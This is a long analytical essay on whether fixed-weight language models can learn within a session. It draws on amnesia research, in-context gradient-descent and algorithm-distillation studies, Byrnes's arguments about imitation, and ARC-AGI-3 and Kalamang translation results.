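The psychologist Brenda Milner also had H.M. trace the outline of a five-pointed star while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror. Most people find this very awkward at first. H.M. improved over ten trials and kept the skill across three days. Squire (2009) recounts in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* that, at the end, H.M. did not remember ever doing the task.

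Later research found that amnesic patients can also learn to read mirror-reversed text and form habits. Neuroscientists now distinguish declarative memory, the conscious knowledge of facts and events that H.M. had largely lost, from several nondeclarative kinds that depend on other parts of the brain. H.M. still had some declarative memory. After living in a bungalow for eight years, he could draw an accurate floor plan of it. In 1968 he recognised President Kennedy on a coin and knew that Kennedy had been assassinated, but not who had succeeded him.

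People often compare deployed language models to amnesic patients, and Transformer compares them to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he can't form new memories. The comparison with the amnesic patient H.M. is loose. His brain went on changing, so he could gain a skill without remembering the practice. A model with fixed weights can't gain skills this way after release. But it can hold far more in its context than H.M. could hold in mind. Squire describes how H.M. kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by repeating it to himself, then lost it as soon as his attention turned elsewhere. A model can still have the number in its context after the subject changes.

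H.M.'s intelligence also depended on 27 years of ordinary learning before the operation. The closest equivalent in a language model is its training before release. His case supports the view that a mind can stay generally intelligent, at least on the usual tests, after most of its lasting learning stops, but it doesn't show that a mind could become intelligent without lasting learning.

Evidence from children bears on this second question. In 1997, the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. They could not reliably remember the day's events, but they had attended ordinary schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. They evidently developed general abilities despite poor memory for events. Their brains kept changing, though, so these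 cases are evidence about whether general intelligence needs fast storage of events, not about whether it is possible with fixed weights.

### Fast and slow learning

H.M. still remembered his schooldays and the jobs of his youth after Scoville removed tissue that he needed for making new memories, so the brain must keep old memories somewhere else. His memory for roughly the three years before the operation was patchy, which suggests that memories move gradually. Squire explains that the inner temporal lobe supports a new memory while connections across the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly change, until the neocortex can support the memory alone.

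In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain this arrangement. A learner has two conflicting needs. It must store a single event immediately, because the event may never happen again, and it must find patterns that hold across thousands of events. A network that makes large changes after each event can store single events but is prone to catastrophic forgetting.

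According to the theory, the brain divides learning between the fast hippocampus and the slow neocortex. After storing an event, the hippocampus replays it to the neocortex many times, for example during sleep, mixed with other experience. Each replay changes the neocortex only a little. The three researchers tried this on a small artificial network that had already learned some facts about animals and plants, adding the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned fast but became less accurate about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the older examples, it learned more slowly and kept nearly everything it had learned before.

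The theory supports premise 2 by explaining why people need a slow system as well as a store of episodes. Remembering separate events doesn't by itself give someone an understanding of birds. But the theory weakens the idea that a learner must store each lesson in its main weights immediately, because the neocortex doesn't do this either. Saved notes are roughly like the store of episodes, and the occasional training of a successor model is roughly like the slow system, although the successor may never be trained on the lessons from a particular firm.

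### A 15-year-old and a 35-year-old

Byrnes argues for lasting learning with the example of a 15-year-old. He suggests that even the best possible system of scratchpads would not replace the 20 years in which she could grow into a 35-year-old world expert in some field. He distinguishes information from knowledge. Notes can record what has happened, but years of learning also give a person new concepts, which she uses to learn further ones. People invented mathematics and science this way over many generations, without anyone giving them the answers.

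This is hard to dispute for people, since access to a library doesn't make a 15-year-old a surgeon. But the comparison applies less well to a language model, which starts with textbook knowledge of most existing fields and so has much less of the 20 years of learning left to do. It applies better when the model has to develop a field that doesn't exist yet, because the necessary concepts are missing from its training. The question is then whether the model can develop those concepts, write them down and use them in its later thinking.

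Defenders of notes reply that people need lasting storage because their working memory is so small. *Real AGI* puts the usual estimate at about four items. The better-known figure of seven applies to things people can repeat silently, like phone numbers. Someone who can keep only four unfamiliar ideas in mind has to move the older ones into long-term memory before taking in more. A model with a dozen novels' worth of text in its context has much less need to do this, and if the context could hold a whole career, it might have no need at all. H.M.'s results partly fit this reply. Milner and colleagues found that he could learn a very simple maze, extremely slowly, if the sequence of turns was short enough to fit into his immediate memory.

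The reply assumes that having something in the context is as good as having learned it. According to *Real AGI*, people and models both seem limited in how much they can usefully get out of working memory, however much fits in it. The changes in the neocortex also appear to do more than free up space, since Squire describes them as making a memory more complex and better connected. Someone who hasn't learned Hungarian can't hold a conversation in it, even with every page of a Hungarian grammar open in front of them. A language model may get much more out of an open grammar than a person does, but only experiments on models can show how much.

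### Being intelligent and becoming an expert

Much of the dispute comes from treating two abilities as one. The first is general intelligence at a given moment, the ability to reason well about whatever is in front of you. The second is the ability to become an expert in something new, which takes months or years. H.M. largely kept the first and lost most of the second. In his forties, with an above-average IQ, he worked at a state rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames. After six months he could not describe the job or the place.

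*Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* includes a case closer to intellectual work. A man in his early twenties was studying for a doctorate when brain inflammation damaged his hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards, his verbal IQ was 116 and his language, perception and planning were normal, but his memory problems forced him to give up the degree. Partial damage can be much less disabling. One of Scoville's patients with a milder memory defect earned her living as a domestic worker and knew the address of a house where she had worked for only two days.

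Premise 1 is therefore convincing if general intelligence includes the ability to become an expert, but doubtful if it means only reasoning well in the moment. Sutskever's example of a superintelligent 15-year-old fits the first meaning, as does the ordinary expectation that a capable new employee will be better at the job after a year.

Premise 2 needs more qualification. The human cases show that expertise depends on keeping results, but not that the results have to come from one's own experiments. Medical students learn a great deal from books and teachers, and experiment themselves mostly to learn skills that words can't fully teach, such as surgery, or to answer questions nobody has answered yet. The results also don't have to last forever. H.M. needed each discovery about the cards for only a few minutes, while a doctoral student needs hers for several years. The work that builds on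 the results determines what a learner has to keep and for how long, so a session that lasted as long as the project could in principle be long enough.

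## Can a network with fixed weights run a learning algorithm?

A session that lasts as long as the project is useful only if the model can learn during it, and according to premise 3, only weight updates produce lasting learning. But a network can carry out a procedure without changing its weights, just as a pocket calculator works out a square root without changing its circuits. If the procedure is a learning algorithm, the learning can happen in the activations and the text, and the weights need only hold the instructions.

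### A step of gradient descent in one layer

Suppose a model's context contains two examples. An input of 1 goes with an output of 2, and an input of 2 goes with an output of 4. The model has to predict the output for an input of 3.

An ordinary learner could assume the rule y = wx and look for the best value of w by gradient descent. It measures its error by half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½ × [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

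The slope of this loss is (w − 2) × 1 + (2w − 4) × 2, or 5w − 10. If w starts at 0, the slope is −10. Gradient descent moves w against the slope, and with a step size of 0.1 the new value is 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The learner now predicts 3 for an input of 3. The right answer is 6, so one step has halved the error.

An attention layer can reach the same prediction without ever computing w. The layer uses its weights to turn each token into three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the key of every earlier token, then adds up the earlier values in proportion to how well they match. Standard attention first converts the matches into shares that add up to one. Linear attention, a simpler version, uses the raw matches. Suppose the weights make each example's key its input and its value its output, and make the query the new input. The match is then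 the product of two inputs, 1 × 3 = 3 for the first example and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second. With the step size of 0.1 also built into the weights, the layer produces

0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3

The two predictions agree because they calculate the same sum in a different order. Starting from zero, gradient descent sets w to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) and then multiplies by 3, while the layer multiplies by 3 first. If the outputs in the context were 5 and 10, the same fixed weights would give 7.5, and so would one step of gradient descent.

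*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear rules with any number of inputs and outputs, and shows how a second layer takes a second step. The first layer also subtracts its prediction for each example from that example's output, so the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer treats these remainders as the outputs and adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5. The ordinary learner's second step raises w to 1.5, which gives the same prediction, 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. In this example, each further step halves the remaining error, so w is within 0.02 of the right value after seven steps.

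To test whether training would find such weights, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on random problems, each with ten examples and its own hidden rule, never repeating one. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent with the best step size. After a simple correction of scale, its weights also almost exactly matched the hand-built ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets worked just as well. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together, which is good evidence that they were doing the same thing.

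Networks with five layers did better than five steps of plain gradient descent, and matched a variant that also rescales the inputs as it runs. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also concerns an improved form of the algorithm, which adjusts the step size separately for each direction.

These were very small networks solving problems without noise, and their match to gradient descent was looser with standard attention. Ordinary text also puts an input and its output in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues arranged the examples that way, a two-layer network apparently used its first layer to pair them up and completed one step of gradient descent instead of two. They expected their account to explain only a limited part of how large models learn in context. But their results do refute the idea that a network must change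 its weights to run a learning algorithm.

### Why depth matters, and what writing adds

Nearly all language models use a network design called the transformer, which stacks its layers in a fixed order. Within one pass, information can travel only upwards through the layers, so a result that layer 7 computes for one token can't reach layer 4 of a later token. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A network with 100 layers that uses one layer per step can take at most 100 steps of gradient descent in a pass, however long its context is. Programs that learn a game from scratch may take millions of steps.

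A network limited to a few steps can still reach the best result if a formula gives it directly. For the two examples above, the best w is (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2²) = 10/5 = 2. A network that used this formula would need only a few layers and would do at least as well as any number of gradient steps. But nobody knows a formula that could replace years of learning chemistry.

Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, loosens the limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can start where the last one ended. The two-layer network in the example could write "1.5", start from that value and reach 1.875 after two more steps. The number of steps can then grow with the length of the text.

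But a written token carries little information. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each one holds at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations behind it are thousands of numbers. One token is enough for a single w, but AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, uses a network with roughly 30 million weights. A language model that wrote out each weight as one token would need about 30 million tokens for one copy of the network, and more for every update.

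### Training a network to learn

Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks on problems where the context included the right answers. A system that learns from its own experiments also has to decide what to try. In 2016, two groups independently trained networks to do this, one including Yan Duan and John Schulman and the other led by Jane Wang at DeepMind. Duan's group called its method RL² because it uses one reinforcement-learning process to produce another.

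The method uses a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives its latest observation, its previous action, the reward for that action and a signal if the attempt has just ended. It makes several attempts at the same task with fixed weights and keeps its hidden state between them. Then an outer process adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the series of attempts, and the network gets a new task. Training a system across many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly is called meta-learning.

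Suppose the outer process trains a network on tasks with two slot machines. One machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which is which varies from task to task. A network that always plays the left-hand machine wins 50% of the time on average. A network that stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss wins 82% of the time in the long run. The outer process therefore favours weights that make the network remember the last result and respond to it. If the weights are then frozen, the network will still find the better machine in a new task.

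In 2023 DeepMind extended the idea with its Adaptive Agent, trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. With its weights frozen, the agent worked out unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players. But the tasks took only minutes, and all came from the same kind of world.

### Algorithm distillation

In RL², the outer process rewards the network for learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, instead tried to get a transformer to learn by imitating a learning algorithm. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and saved its full history on each, from its first attempts to its best. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories from the preceding observations, actions and rewards. Since the play improves over each history,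 the transformer can predict well only if it captures some of the improvement. Finally, they froze its weights and gave it new tasks with an empty context, which it filled with its own attempts.

In one of these environments, Dark Room, an agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid and sees only its own position. One square gives a reward, but the agent can't see which. A harder version has an invisible key and an invisible door, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. In a third environment, the agent sees images of a 3D maze and has to find a hidden platform.

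The transformer improved by trial and error in all of these. It equalled RL²'s final performance on the grids and came within 13% of it in the maze. It also needed fewer attempts than the algorithm it had imitated, although that algorithm ended up slightly better. A transformer that had seen only expert play mostly failed to improve. In-context learning first appeared when the context was about as long as one attempt, and near-perfect play required a context spanning two to four. Laskin and colleagues call this need for a long context the main limitation, because attempts at most interesting tasks are far longer.

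*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, proposes a much simpler explanation for the Dark Room results. The 81 tasks differ only in which square gives the reward. The agent can wander until its context includes a successful attempt, then return to where that attempt ended. A transformer that had learned this rule would score well without containing a general learning algorithm. The same explanation covers the failure of the expert-trained version, because every attempt in its training data succeeded and so it had no examples of changing behaviour after a failure.

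Another of the paper's experiments is somewhat harder to explain away. The agent chooses among ten slot machines, and the good ones were nearly always odd-numbered in training but even-numbered in the test. The transformer did almost as well as the algorithm it had imitated, while RL² did clearly worse. The transformer had evidently learned to follow the rewards and not just to prefer odd numbers. Still, following the rewards is also a simple rule. In each of these tasks, the agent has to discover only one or two facts, and it never has to use one discovery to make a more difficult one. Answering the critique would require a stronger demonstration, such as an agent trained only on Dark Room that goes on to learn about keys and locked boxes.

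Later researchers tried to widen the range of tasks. In 2023, Louis Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on learning histories from a single task, randomly scrambling the task's inputs and actions so that it looked like many tasks. They reported that the transformer could learn quite different control tasks. OmniRL, a system from 2025, trained on large numbers of computer-generated decision problems and then adapted to unseen standard test tasks, but it did not outperform good agents trained for each task with ordinary reinforcement learning. A paper submitted to a 2026 conference, which proposed a variant of algorithm distillation, still described the existing methods as unstable, costly and dependent on large, carefully chosen datasets.

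### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Byrnes thinks this research has not shown that a transformer can learn to learn. He points out that someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat the final opponent in a video game, and then does it in two, has learned how to beat that opponent but hasn't necessarily become better at learning. As a test, he suggests ending the training histories before the teacher reaches its best play. If the transformer has learned to learn, it should keep improving beyond the best play in those histories, and Byrnes has found no paper that reports this.

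Byrnes has a more general reason to expect failure, which he illustrates with the Deep Q-network, a program DeepMind introduced in 2013 that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates how much reward each possible move will eventually bring, and after playing it adjusts its weights to make the estimates more accurate. Suppose a developer trains a transformer on histories of such a program learning the game Breakout over a million steps, starting from random play. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it continue the sequence by itself. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving over another ten million moves and end up playing far better than the program did in the histories, even if all ten million moves fit into its context.

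Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator, such as Solomonoff induction, would succeed. This theoretical method of prediction considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. With enough data, it would find the Deep Q-network's program and continue the sequence by running it. No real computer can consider every program. Training a transformer searches only among the things a transformer can do, and ends with whichever comes closest to the teacher. The transformer would have to reproduce in its activations what the teacher does by changing its own weights over millions of steps. Byrnes adds that searching for a good learning algorithm takes an enormous amount of computation. Even ambitious searches cover only possibilities that about 100 bits can describe, and the code of a full learning algorithm contains far more information than that.

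He concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out with code that changes the weights, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today or Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, because its training data could have included writing by both kinds of people. But he thinks it can't imitate the process that turns one into the other, at least not in a way that would also work for someone who spends years developing a field that doesn't exist yet.

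Borrowing Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Byrnes imagines sealing a country of human geniuses off from the world for 100 years, with a virtual reality to live in, and opening it to find whole new sciences and schools of philosophy. He expects nothing like this from language models with fixed weights, however long their contexts. If the country were sealed for only a minute, he thinks future models might do as well as the people. People hardly have time to form a new concept in a minute, and the work of von Oswald and colleagues suggests that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning.

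The example isolates the disputed point well. Both the geniuses and the models would write books. Every child born in the sealed country would learn from those books by changing the connections in her brain, but every new session would have to start from the same weights and read the books again. The example doesn't show how much a model could gain from reading them. For that, Byrnes relies on a further claim that models can't fluently use a set of interrelated new concepts that appear only in their context.

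Byrnes applies the argument both to language models trained only by imitation and to those also trained with reinforcement learning, as developers now do. If the only practical way to get the results of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, then no kind of training, including meta-learning, can produce a network with fixed weights that does the same learning. But he warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. The argument doesn't cover a system that repeatedly trains on its own output, because that system would be updating its weights, though he doubts that it would work either.

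### What a network can compute and what training will find

The impossibility claim fails in its strictest form. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved in 2021 that a transformer that can keep feeding its outputs back in can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their proof assumes unlimited steps and exact arithmetic. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later studied how the length of the chain of thought affects what transformers with limited precision can compute. Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems suited to shallow, highly parallel circuits. If the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve within a similar limit.

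Training a Deep Q-network for a set number of steps is such a problem. So in principle, a transformer with fixed weights could write out the Q-network's weights, compute each update in text and continue until it ran out of room. A real context window would fill up quickly, but the obstacle would be limited space rather than the transformer's fixed weights.

Byrnes accepts this but considers it beside the point. A model could carry out the steps of a program without understanding what the program was for, as a clerk could, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Premise 3 is therefore weaker than its wording, "only weight updates keep results", suggests. Byrnes is claiming that, in practice, nothing else will keep them well enough with a feasible amount of computation.

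The theorems also don't show how to find the necessary weights. Training favours whatever predicts the data or earns the reward, and a shortcut often does this as well as a real learning algorithm. In Dark Room, both a full reinforcement-learning algorithm and the rule "go back to where you were rewarded" fit most of the histories. The rule is much simpler, so we should expect the transformer to find it first. In von Oswald's problems, every context had a new rule to learn and no shortcut was available. There, training found gradient descent. So whether a model learns to learn may depend largely on whether its training tasks can be solved without learning.

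Byrnes's critics argue that as developers train models on longer tasks, the models will more often have to discover something early in a task and use it later, so a model that learns during the task will earn more reward than one that relies on what it already knows. But the outer process needs a result before it can adjust anything. Ten-minute tasks can give it thousands of results in the time that month-long tasks give it a few, unless the developer runs many copies at once or simulates the month. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik expect the same difficulty with their simulated lifetimes. Training on short tasks and hoping that the model will also learn during long ones would probably be cheaper, but existing experiments have hardly tested whether this works.

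### Copying a learner or matching its results

Much of Byrnes's argument concerns whether a fixed-weight model can reproduce a particular learner, update by update. General intelligence doesn't obviously require that. The formula that immediately gives w = 2 solves the problem without imitating gradient descent. A model could improve at Breakout by keeping a list of what went wrong and testing one change at a time, which is closer to how a person would practise. If the list were useful, the model would need far fewer than ten million moves.

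The Deep Q-network needs so many steps partly because it starts with random weights, whereas a language model already knows a great deal about balls, bats and games. A million steps of weight updates is therefore a poor measure of how much the model would still have to learn. As with Byrnes's 15-year-old, this head start helps much less in a field that nobody has invented yet, and his sealed country is meant to be that kind of case.

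One critic said that ten years ago he would have concluded by the same reasoning that no transformer could do eight hours of a software engineer's work, which includes learning one's way around an unfamiliar program. Byrnes replied that the models don't need to learn anything new for this. They have read perhaps two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century of reading day and night, and someone with that experience could do such tasks by recombining what she already knew. He may well be right, but this reply makes his position harder to test, since he could explain almost any success the same way. He is also conceding that a system can accomplish a good deal without learning in his sense.

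### Notes, caches and recurrent networks

The most persistent objection to Byrnes is that adding to a model's context can substitute for changing its weights. As a transformer runs, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. One critic argued that there is no deep difference between using changed weights and using a changed cache to produce the next token. The model could work out a new idea, write a clear explanation of it and use the cached explanation whenever the idea came up.

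Byrnes answers that every pass starts at the bottom layer with the same weights and has only a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of the context. An idea that depends on a long series of other new ideas may need more layers than the network has. He regards the model's notes as more pages in the textbook, and argues that they won't help if no textbook could explain the idea within one pass.

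He overstates this when he says that the model processes its context from scratch each time. The middle layers can read what the middle layers computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to redo all the work. His point about the lowest layers stands, because they have access only to the shallow results of other low layers. The critic replied that good notes could shorten the series of steps. A well-chosen explanation might let the low layers recognise in one step what originally took fifty, and reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suited it. The critic admitted that current models are bad at this and that the method might be very inefficient. Neither could determine from the structure of the network alone how much such notes can help.

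A recurrent network would avoid some of the difficulty, because its hidden state passes through the same weights at every step, so the number of successive steps can grow with the length of the input. A hidden state of a billion numbers could in principle do the job of another network's billion weights. Byrnes agrees, but expects that training would never find such a solution and that running it would take many times more computation than running the other learning algorithm directly. This is an engineering judgement, and he doesn't offer a proof. On a very small scale, one of his readers trained a recurrent network to imitate a slot-machine algorithm over 50 steps and reported that it kept learning until the hundredth.

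Another critic described how a language model could write out AlphaZero's method as text. A Go board with an estimate of the value of each move takes up several hundred tokens, so a context of 200,000 tokens could hold about 200 boards, enough for the 14 most promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model could examine the resulting positions and use them to improve its original estimates. Byrnes had little objection to this, because in the critic's version the model then updates its weights on the improved estimates, so the lasting improvement is still in the weights.

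In a similar exchange, Byrnes proposed an experiment that would test his claim more directly. Researchers would stop AlphaZero's training when it reached a chess rating of 2,500, about the level of a grandmaster. They would then train a transformer on the whole history of AlphaZero's improvement, freeze the transformer's weights and see whether it could continue to 3,500, far above any human player. Byrnes is certain that it couldn't. His opponent thought that a future imitation learner could, if it were allowed about as many practice games as AlphaZero would have needed. Even a rise to 2,700 would go beyond what Laskin and colleagues showed, because their transformer finished slightly behind the algorithm it imitated.

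## How much do models learn from their own experiments within a session?

Taking over from AlphaZero at a rating of 2,500 and reaching 3,500 would be an extreme test of learning within a session. Researchers have given large commercial models easier tests. In some, the model plays an unfamiliar game whose rules it has to work out. In others, it gets a long text full of new information that it has to apply. The weights stay fixed throughout, so whatever the model learns has to be in its context.

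### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released a collection of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a made-up example, a player might find that one key moves a blue square left, grey cells block it, and yellow cells turn red when it touches them. The player would still have to guess that turning every yellow cell red completes the level.

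The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones, so the player has to remember what it learns. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers required that a program making a million random moves fail to beat any level after the first. They also required each game to differ from the others and from existing video games. They published 25 games as a demonstration and test the companies' models on 55 others, which they keep off the internet.

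The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level. This shows only that some people can solve each game, and a typical person may not be able to solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the records of the public games that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes a person slightly better than the middle as the baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the model needs a, then

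level score = (h / a)²

A model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Models that beat the baseline earn a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a model completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its score for the game is

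(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) / 15 = 11.25%

If it had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 40%. The final score is the average over all games. Thinking does not lower the score, however long it takes, because only moves in the game count as actions.

### From half a percent to full marks

When the games came out, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the April revision of the paper. A system could get about the same score by completing the first level of four of the 55 games as efficiently as a person and failing everything else. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

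OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and the company suspected the test software. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that this software deleted the model's private reasoning about the game after each move, keeping only the moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest moves as well. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, which summarises older context. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

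ARC Prize replied that using one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, keeps the comparison between companies fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. That is a reasonable way to rank models, but OpenAI's experiment is more informative than the ranking about what a model can learn with fixed weights. The weights were identical in both runs, and the model learned much more when it could read its own earlier thoughts, so part of its apparent inability to learn was due to the harness.

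In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra got 96.7% in the adapter, far more than it got at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including its own earlier coverage, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. A fair comparison, with both models in the Standard harness, still shows a very large rise in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

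Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It does not list the harness used for each score, but it puts GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the top scores probably come from setups where the provider's software manages the context.

Smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 2.55% on it, but 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. Inferring a rule from examples someone else chose is evidently a different skill from deciding what to try next, and the leading models acquired the second skill only in 2026.

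### How Astra plays

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes that Astra wrote for itself. Astra developed a terse algebraic shorthand for each game, recording where the objects were, how long each movable part was, which cell to click to lengthen it, and the order of the next moves. Other models had done something similar, but less precisely.

In another setup Astra could also write and run programs. For one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the rules of combat and one to predict the patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on screen. This is quite close to what premise 2 means by experiment, since the model forms a guess, acts on it and corrects it. The human testers had no computer to program, so a score from this setup can't be compared with theirs.

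Astra also needed little experience. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that solved a game would have to explore much more than a person. In these games, a model with fixed weights learned from less experience than people did, whereas AlphaStar's thousands of years of practice had made slow learning look like a general fault of AI systems. But Astra needed a lot of computation, and the run cost about $315 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus bonuses.

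StochasticGoose won the preview competition of August 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small network that trained itself by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. It updated its weights as it played and mostly searched for a winning combination. The preview used different games, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but updating the weights did not make up for how little the network knew at the start.

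### What the games leave out

A rise from 0.5% to nearly 100% in about six months raises the suspicion that developers trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt showed grids of numbers without mentioning the test's name or colours, yet the model translated the numbers into the right colours in its reasoning. A company could likewise generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on them.

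Such practice could teach the model what kinds of rules to expect in the hidden games and how to look for them, though the model would still have to discover the actual rules while playing. As with von Oswald's problems, training on tasks that each have a new rule may be a good way to produce a network that learns in context. But the model's result on the hidden games would then be weaker evidence about how it copes with a field unlike anything in its training.

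The games are also short. People who finished one took a median of about eight minutes. The rules never change, nothing depends on chance, and every game has a definite way to win. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Byrnes could easily accept the result, since he already grants that future models might match a country of geniuses sealed off for one minute, and eight minutes is much closer to that than to a hundred years.

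Models have finished longer games. GPT-5.6 Sol used only images of the screen to beat Pokémon FireRed, which usually takes a person tens of hours. But the game came out in 2004, and there are many guides to it online. The model also won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, though knowing the first Slay the Spire helps considerably. A task that is both long and new would be the hard case. The technician who learns to recognise macrophages on one laboratory's slides faces such a task. She needs weeks of examples, and some of the answers she gets may be wrong.

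### Concepts that appear only in the context

Byrnes predicts that language models would "crash and burn" if somebody filled their context window with many complex, interdependent concepts that appear nowhere in the training data. He thinks a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if all or nearly all of them are already in its weights, because the training data used them properly many times. If he is right, a model could never use a new science that was only in its context, however long that context was.

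A proper test of the prediction needs many ideas, each of which makes sense only in terms of the others, and some assurance that these ideas are new to the model. A model that learns one made-up word from a definition is therefore not a counterexample, and neither is one that learns the five or six rules of a puzzle game. Astra's shorthand does not qualify either because, although it was new, it consisted of familiar algebra and coordinates.

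Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and it was almost absent from the internet, so language models could have learned little of it in training. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. Tanzer studied the same material and took the same test, and the best model of the time did somewhat worse than he did. Early in 2024 Google put the whole grammar into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as Tanzer had.

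Later that year, Seth Aycock and colleagues tested which parts of the grammar book helped. They gave models either its grammatical explanations or its example sentences with translations, and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on the same sentences did about as well as a language model with the book. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

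Even with this criticism, the experiment shows that the models learned something in context that was not in their weights, and they did not crash. However, they seem to have learned it mostly by matching new sentences to similar ones, and they made little use of the interlocking rules that Byrnes's claim is about. The person in the comparison was a beginner with some hours of study, so equalling him falls well short of fluency. All of these models are now more than two years old.

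### Learning from expert documents

*CL-bench* (2026), by Dou and colleagues, is a more recent test that covers many subjects. It has 1,899 tasks, each with a document written by an expert. The documents contain invented material or knowledge from obscure specialties. In some tasks, the model has to reason with unfamiliar facts, apply a new system of rules or follow a procedure. In others, it has to work out a pattern from data. The documents average about 10,000 tokens, and the longest has 65,000, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), a follow-up from July.

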